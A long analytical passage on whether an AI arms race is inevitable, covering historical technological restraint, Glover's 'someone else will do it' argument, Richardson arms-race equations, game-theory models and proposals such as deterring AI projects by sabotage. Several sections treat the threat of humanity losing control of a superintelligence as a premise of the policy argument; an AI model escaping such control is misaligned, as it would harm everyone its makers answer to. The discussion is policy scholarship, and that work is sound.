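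Determinists can answer with Heilbroner's point that technology follows a more predictable course once markets guide it. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say which earlier societies were heading toward it. This uncertainty is a good reason to study old cases, but it does not show that AI companies have as much freedom as the people of Cahokia had.

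The similarities between the Aztecs and the Spaniards are also very general. Both had armies, but only the Spaniards had steel swords, horses and ocean-going ships. Differences like these matter to anyone deciding whether to race. Drago adds that the theory is unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always say that a missing technology would have come later. That objection is fair when applied to the claim that a technology will eventually arrive, because the claim sets no deadline.

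### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues know that people have held some technologies back. They think restraint works only if a technology has good substitutes or brings benefits slowly, and fails when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This theory is better than simply calling technology inevitable because evidence could show it to be wrong. A fair test requires judging how large and quick the advantage was before looking at whether people gave the technology up.

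Human cloning fits the theory. Scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and President Bill Clinton then declared a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. A human clone born in 1998 would be only 28 today, so anyone who had hoped to profit from the clone's talents would just be starting to do so. Barnett and colleagues therefore think that a generation of restraint is weak evidence about whether people would hold back from technologies with immediate benefits. The case does show that restraint can spread without a treaty. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, although it could make them more competitive and they never explicitly agreed to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies there.

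Nuclear power offered larger and earlier gains, but it had substitutes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that holding back nuclear power has sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year. Safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity had cut the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. After that, companies built fewer plants and learned less from them, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build more plants.

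Coal and gas made this restraint easier. But both France and Italy had access to them, and France built many reactors while Italy banned them, so substitutes cannot be the whole explanation. People can also create a substitute. Drago points out that governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Drago hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that help workers instead of replacing them, which Workshop Labs is building. Barnett and colleagues doubt that such tools can compete in the long run. They argue that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone there.

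Two of Heninger's other cases are harder for the theory to explain. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet nobody ran a challenge trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines after slower trials.

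The other case is geoengineering, in particular spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Nothing else is likely to cool it as fast. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the global benefit by mid-century at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Large countries have not done it because they do not know how risky it is, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented much of the research that could establish this.

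In both cases, however, most of the benefit would have gone to the public. It is unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms to others. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could have captured the value the biggest reason to doubt its examples. Geoengineering is the stronger example because a large country could expect to gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year, more than the entire cost.

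Biological weapons are a more worrying case. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

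This is good evidence for premise 4, because one great power stopped and the other carried on, but it does little to show that stopping was a mistake. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its restraint does not seem to have harmed it. Germ weapons act slowly and can spread to the side that uses them, so their military advantage was doubtful. Belief in premise 4 also helped to keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that he had been sure the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991 and found nothing.

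Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test because no other weapon can do the same job. Several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread, but fewer than President John F. Kennedy feared. In 1963 he worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Premise 4 requires only one builder, so it is consistent with this history, but the danger also depends on how many builders there are.

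By Barnett and colleagues' standard, AI is closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear power. Its advantages look large and quick, nothing else offers them, and companies expect to capture much of their value. AI Impacts gives two more reasons for pessimism. Inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. And halving the number of reactors roughly halves the nuclear waste, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone.

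Heninger is more hopeful in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. He argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread, because innovation requires educated people, capital and the rule of law, while copying requires much less. If so, a few rich countries could slow the most advanced AI even if they could not control older models. A commenter objected that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and recover its costs a few years later, so policymakers would find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power.

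Grace gives a different reason to doubt that dangerous AI is irresistible. If a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, building it gives them no advantage. They might still build it by mistake, or because they expected to control it, but that would be an error that better evidence about the danger could correct, rather than the result of a deep economic force.

The record of restraint is probably incomplete, because a technology that people quietly abandon leaves few traces. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates, including nuclear explosions for construction. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but many still need proper study, and some may involve technologies that simply did not work well.

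### What a delay is worth

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, but not forgo it. They treat this concession as minor, but it gives up much of the claim that resistance is futile. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often make a similar mistake by treating a temporary delay as no delay at all.

Delay can matter even when a technology is certain to arrive, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if the technology arrived now, it would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that killed 10 million people, for an expected toll of 2 million. Suppose also that each year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. A two-year delay would then reduce the chance of disaster to 11.25 per cent and the expected toll to 1,125,000, saving 875,000 lives in expectation.

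Delay also postpones the technology's benefits. If it would save 200,000 lives a year, perhaps through new medicines, a two-year delay would lose 400,000 lives and the net gain would fall to 475,000. If safety work removed only 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the delay would save 195,000 lives, fewer than half the number lost. With these figures, a two-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than four percentage points. Amodei's view that a year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk from AI is a claim about how quickly safety work reduces risk, and it could be right or wrong even if the technology is certain to arrive.

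One company usually cannot delay the technology by two years. If its restraint delayed the technology by a month, the net gain under the more hopeful assumption would be about 31,000 lives. That gain disappears if a competitor immediately takes over the work, and it becomes a loss if the competitor is more reckless. A competitor whose system arrived on the same day with a 25 per cent chance of disaster would add half a million expected deaths. The risk of being replaced by a more reckless competitor is the best reason for a careful developer to stay in the race, but it holds only if the developer really is more careful and its presence does not make everyone else go faster.

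A delay can also change how a technology is developed. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work then resumed. They never meant to abandon the technology, and within a decade companies were using it to make insulin.

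In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism but still thinks the path matters. Keller draws a comparison with the British Empire, which was bound to break up. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, whereas Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller worries that speeding up AI leaves society less time to prepare, but also that delay would cause deaths, for example by keeping safer self-driving cars off the roads.

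People tend to apply the futility claim in only one direction. Bostrom observed in *Superintelligence* that when a government proposes to cut funding for a risky field, researchers object that other countries will take over the work. Hardly anyone objects to an increase on the grounds that other countries will then do less. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks that people who truly believed in inevitability would not need to recruit. That goes a little too far, since people can still hasten something that is certain to happen. But if engineers can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, they can also help delay it by refusing to join.

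### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if the futility claim is true and a company's restraint would change nothing, the conclusion that the company may build the technology needs a separate argument. The philosopher Glover examines this step in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover observes that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, because someone else is always willing to do the work.

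Glover still takes the excuse seriously, because he judges actions by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, explains that in his view an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong. His main reply is that people are often mistaken about whether their actions make a difference.

Sometimes the difference one person makes is too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, having developed scruples, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, rather than none. By the same reasoning, a thousand engineers who each bring a dangerous system forward by a few hours cannot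 all claim to have done nothing. But the example does not refute the weapons scientist, because a scientist who refuses the work can be replaced, whereas the beans an absent bandit would have taken stay in the bowls.

Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute the scientist either. If the question takes into account that a replacement is waiting, it leads to the same answer as before. If it leaves that out, it can lead to terrible decisions. Glover's example is a state in a balance of terror that might disarm because everyone would be safer if all states did, and then find that no other state has. Advocates of racing are right to insist that a country must consider what its rivals will actually do.

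Glover finds side effects a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down the job can do more useful work elsewhere. A refusal on principle may influence colleagues, and the next candidate would probably not have made one. Refusals may also set off what Glover calls a spiral, in which each one makes the next more likely, much as people sell a currency because others are selling it. A scientist who takes the job to slow the work down has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of life. But Glover admits that side effects do not always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job.

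For AI, the effect of a refusal therefore depends largely on who refuses. According to Drago, Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars and had to add another half a billion to recruit him. Companies do not pay such sums for people they can easily replace. A leading company that stopped would also influence governments and competitors far more than a junior engineer who resigned. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which is making even the best researchers easier to replace.

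Some people think it is wrong to take part in an evil even if it will happen anyway. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Drago takes a similar view of AI and compares blaming the incentives to saying "I was only following orders."

Glover suspects that people who follow this principle sometimes keep their hands clean at other people's expense. He discusses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to free nineteen if a visitor will shoot one. If the visitor refuses, nineteen more people die. But if a replacement would do exactly the same work as the weapons scientist, the scientist's refusal does not make the world worse, so even someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to criticise it.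 The futility claim can therefore show at most that an actor may build the technology. To show that the actor should build it, an advocate of racing has to use premise 5 to argue that the replacement would be worse.

### Inevitability claims from opposite sides

Both people who welcome AI and people who fear it call it unstoppable. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three opposed camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) expects AI to entrench existing injustice. They find that each camp presents the future of AI as largely fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy.

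MIRI wants governments to create a global "off switch" for superintelligence, and DAIR thinks communities can refuse to build harmful systems. Both therefore reject premise 4, that the technology will be built anyway, however gloomy they are about what will happen if nobody acts. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's view fatalistic, but MIRI predicts disaster unless governments act, which implies that they can prevent it.

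Other people who feared AI did accept premise 4. Grace describes years of conversations in which they dismissed slowing AI down as hopeless because it would mean coordinating too many people. Some of them instead planned to build a perfectly good superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one. Grace points out that they were enthusiastic about tackling the enormous difficulties of that plan, but treated the difficulties of slowing down as a reason not to try.

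## What makes a competition an arms race

Even if somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway, a country does not have to try to build it first. It could strengthen its defences, rely on weapons it already has, or offer its rival a deal. Advocates of racing reject these alternatives because they believe a rival's victory would be worse than the added danger of going fast (premise 5). Whether they are right depends partly on how the rival responds, which theories of arms races are meant to explain.

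An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power mainly in response to each other. A country that buys tanks because its tank manufacturers want orders may arm just as fast without being in an arms race. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that the sporting metaphor can mislead, because arms races, unlike athletic races, have no finishing line.

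### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the levels of arms of two countries, A and B, his model of an arms race is

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. In the first equation, ky is A's reaction to B's arms, so k measures how strongly A responds to a threat. The term −ax slows A's buildup, because keeping up a large force is expensive and tiring. The constant g stands for A's grievances against B, which make A arm even if B has no weapons. This constant is negative if A is content. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for B.

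Suppose that a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 1, and that neither country has any arms at first. Because of their grievances, each starts arming at a rate of 1 a year. When each has 0.5, the rate is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, half the starting rate. At x = y = 1, the rate is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and both stop adding arms.

Now suppose that both countries react three times as strongly, so that k = l = 3. While their arms are equal, each country's arms grow at a rate of 3x − 2x + 1, or x + 1, so the more they have, the faster they arm. If both start with no arms, each has about 1.7 after one year, 6.4 after two and 147 after five.

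In general, the build-up settles if ab is greater than kl, that is, if fatigue and expense outweigh the two countries' reactions to each other. Grievances are not part of this condition. In the second example, even if g and h are both −1, meaning both countries are content, their arms grow without limit if each starts with more than 1. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's view that much of what people blame on "aggressive intentions" is only defensiveness.

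Whether the build-up settles also depends on what each country reacts to. The notes show that it always settles if each responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. Both countries can be satisfied with matching each other. But if each insists on having one and a half times what the other has, they cannot both be ahead, so the build-up settles only if expense holds them back enough.

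Slow information can also keep an arms competition from settling. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) studies a version in which countries respond to the arms that both had some time earlier. With the numbers from the first example, a delay of more than about six months keeps the two countries from settling at steady levels of arms. If one starts slightly ahead, the lead passes back and forth between them and gets larger each time. This is a reason to worry about secret AI projects, which rivals may learn about late.

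Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent £199 million on defence in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which their combined spending exceeded £195 million, as the model predicts for an arms race in which spending grows faster and faster.

The fit is very good, but it is to only four data points. Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, or because two countries both fear a third. He finds little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real rivalries. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They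 show how an arms race can arise between countries that want peace, but not that any particular build-up is one. Likewise, rapid growth in American spending on AI does not prove that Americans are reacting to China.

### The security dilemma

In 1950, the political scientist John Herz named Richardson's vicious circle the "security dilemma". What one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe and prompts it to respond. Herz reasoned that where no higher authority protects groups from each other, each has to gather power to feel safe. This alarms the others, who prepare for the worst, so nobody ever feels safe enough to stop.

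In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma is less severe, and countries are more likely to cooperate, when they lose little by being cheated, gain little by cheating, and expect each other to cooperate. It also helps if defence is easier than attack, and if each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. For example, fortresses on a country's border frighten its neighbours less than bombers do.

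Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to distinguish. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and an outsider cannot easily tell which the owner intends.

The security dilemma applies to countries that mainly want to be safe. If a rival intends to conquer others, reassuring it will not help and may encourage it. People who think China wants to dominate the world therefore have some reason to reject advice based on the security dilemma. But a frightened country and an aggressive one may make the same preparations, so a rival's arms buildup is weak evidence of its intentions.

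### The same choice in two games

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows what such a rivalry depends on. Suppose A and B can each race or hold back. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them mainly to rank the outcomes. Their first table, a prisoner's dilemma, represents AI competition as advocates of racing see it.

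| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the true situation is closer to a stag hunt. The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, which Jervis also used, about hunters who will all eat well if they work together to trap a stag. But each may be tempted to leave and chase a hare, especially if he suspects the others will.

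| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by holding back if B does, and by racing if B races. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too.

The two games differ in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. That depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat (premise 5). Suppose a victory is worth 1, a defeat 0 and a disaster −C. If both sides hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster and otherwise wins. If both race, they are equally likely to win, but the chance of disaster rises to 25 per cent.

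If its rival holds back, A then gets 0.85 − 0.15C by racing and 0.5 by holding back too, so racing is better only if C is below about 2.3. If its rival races, A gets 0.375 − 0.25C by racing and −0.15C by holding back, so racing is better only if C is below 3.75. The rivalry is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 2.3 and a stag hunt when C is between about 2.3 and 3.75. When C is above 3.75, each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does.

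With these numbers, premise 5 means that C is below 3.75, since it compares racing with letting the rival win. A government that puts C at 3 can therefore accept premise 5 and still have good reason to hold back if its rival does. To show that the government should race regardless, an advocate has to argue that victory is worth the danger even when nobody else is racing, which is harder to defend as self-protection.

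Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar results with a fuller model. The 15 per cent figure comes from their paper and is based on surveys of AI researchers. Their model lets one country be ahead, so it also allows for a case where the leader pauses because it fears disaster, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level, as the leading American and Chinese models have recently been. They think the conditions for a stable pause are still limited, but improve as more people come to fear losing control of AI.

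Governments have disagreed about C before. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" puts C very low. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall it in *Superintelligence Strategy* and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Some scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The scientists calculated that the real risk was lower and went ahead.

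### The hydrogen bomb

The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is probably the best-documented case of a government choosing between racing and restraint. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, which nobody yet knew how to make. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, and there is no clear limit to how large it can be.

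The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war. At the end of October the committee judged that a determined effort would have a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but all eight members present opposed making that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that its dangers to humanity would "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They hoped American restraint would set an example.

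The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to promise not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments could detect a test, so a country would struggle to break its promise in secret. They were proposing a stag hunt in which each side could watch what the other did.

The committee expected people to object that the Soviets might build the hydrogen bomb anyway. The six replied that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In other words, they thought the United States would lose little by holding back alone.

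Lewis Strauss, a member of the Commission, told President Harry Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The military chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three main advisers on the matter for about seven minutes. By one account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

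In November 1952, the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion in August 1953, and a hydrogen bomb of the modern type in November 1955.

Truman's advisers were right about the Soviet programme. Soviet scientists had been studying a hydrogen bomb since the mid-1940s, with some help from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the work in 1948 and soon thought of the design the Soviets tested in 1953. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead. Truman's announcement may still have made the work more urgent, since the Soviet government ordered its scientists to develop a hydrogen bomb less than a month later.

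But that does not show that the United States had to hurry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could safely have waited. The United States had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and in 1952 it tested one about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. York thought the United States would have caught up soon after any Soviet hydrogen bomb test. His critics can fairly reply that Truman could not have known how long the Soviets would take, and that even a brief Soviet monopoly might have been dangerous.

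The hydrogen bomb case is therefore good evidence for premise 4 but much weaker evidence for the conclusion that one should build first. It is also a poor guide to the dangers of AI in one respect, because developing the bomb quickly did not create a risk that it would act against its makers.

### Is the competition in AI an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security objected to calling competition over AI an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose forces or military budgets grow unusually fast, and the Pentagon was then spending less than 1 per cent of its budget on AI. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. He still saw a danger that, even without an arms race, countries afraid of falling behind would deploy military AI before testing it properly.

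An advocate of racing can answer that military budgets are the wrong measure, because if superintelligence would bring military dominance, the data centres that private companies are building for it are a military build-up too. This is a good reply if premise 2 is true in its strong sense, but Scharre's objection stands if AI works more like electricity.

Other critics grant that a race to AGI is possible but doubt that one has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies were publishing many of their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chip sales to China, which a government determined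 to win would hardly do.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cites the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in working towards superintelligence. This argument does not count against an agreement that also binds Alibaba.

### Would the winner be better off?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. They accept that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

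A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's AI project before that happened. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. But a rival that did not understand would not be racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. If the rival expects to win, the race must be very close, so the leader has no spare time for safety. Spying can also erase the lead, and a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack.

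Critics would probably reply that great powers usually tolerate frightening weapons programmes. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. Rendall and colleagues concede that it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing. But they think either might take that risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might also enter a crisis expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already end up fighting over.

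The second danger in Katzke and Futerman's argument is losing control of AI. They reason that AI could give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since otherwise other countries would keep up. But AI that improves that fast is also the hardest to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for deciding when to stop development, which are of little use to a developer that will not stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

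Aschenbrenner answers that a large lead would give the United States time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the American government would use the time for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner's plan could work under a more careful government, but a country cannot be sure who will be in power when it has to make that choice.

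Katzke and Futerman's third danger is that an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overpower their own country's courts and legislature. Advocates of racing can reply that American institutions at least have a chance of restraining such power, whereas China's one-party state would start without such limits. That is a reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but not a reason for either country to race.

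Rendall and colleagues also count losing among the risks of racing. This is their weakest point, because a competitor that might lose does not improve its odds by slowing down. The risk matters mainly if the rival would not have raced without provocation.

### What if the rival races anyway?

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government that accepts these dangers might still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will then build the superintelligence, even though doing so might destroy humanity. The 20 per cent is fixed in this example, but if an agreement with China could reduce it to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better not to build.

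How much a country must trust its rival before holding back depends on the stakes. In Katzke and Futerman's table, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. With these values, a country should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if it rates holding back alone at −20, because it would then be at its rival's mercy, it would have to be more than 72 per cent sure of the rival's restraint. The best reply to the stag hunt from advocates of racing is that mutual restraint may be the best outcome and still be too risky to attempt.

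Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing its payoffs in three steps. They first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, which leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because a lead may not bring dominance. The game becomes a stag hunt when they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation is possible. They admit that if it isn't, and AGI would bring dominance, racing may be one of the few ways a country can protect itself.

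Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that compliance with an agreement can be verified. They draw on research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and can check compliance without learning other secrets. General controls on AI would meet neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its huge data centres. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to spot. Spotting one seems harder than they allow, since companies now build huge data centres for ordinary products too.

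### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty to fail without a threat behind it, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They also reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence, because China could see it by satellite and would not wait for it to finish. Instead they propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country tries to gain dominance, its rivals disable its project.

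Rivals could start by spying on the project. They might then secretly corrupt its training data, attack its cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could not easily protect its project from these attacks. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing an accidental war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what would provoke each response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

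In the prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage would lower the value of racing alone. If that value fell from 4 to 2, the game would become a stag hunt, and neither side would need to trust the other's good intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a bid for dominance but still want countries to compete in making chips and using AI in their economies and armed forces.

An advocate of racing can reply that the threat is not believable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, but AI improves a little at a time, and it is unclear which improvement would justify bombing a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are undecided about the proposal, add that better AI may help developers keep saboteurs out. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of faulty intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum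 also expect better algorithms to reduce the need for large data centres, so sabotage would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that rival countries share what they learn about AI safety, which requires much less trust. Each has a reason to do so, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a lock on a bomb, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Governments would have to choose carefully which methods to share.

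## Models and experiments on racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, rather than just whether to race or hold back as in the games described so far, so one can calculate how much safety the competition removes. Teams that share their safety methods may also reveal how far they have got, and in this model that knowledge can make a disaster more likely.

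### Why the less careful team wins

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others.

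Precautions lower a team's score, so a team can improve its chances by taking fewer of them. Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

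se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Every team chooses complete safety if µ, the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, is at least as large as the teams' enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance rises to 80 per cent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero.

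In the model, "enmity" measures how bad a team considers defeat compared with disaster, which is the subject of premise 5, rather than how much it hates its rivals. On the scale used earlier, where victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and disaster −C, an enmity of 1 means that C is 0, so the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The most alarming results come from this case. An enmity of 0.25 means that C is 3.

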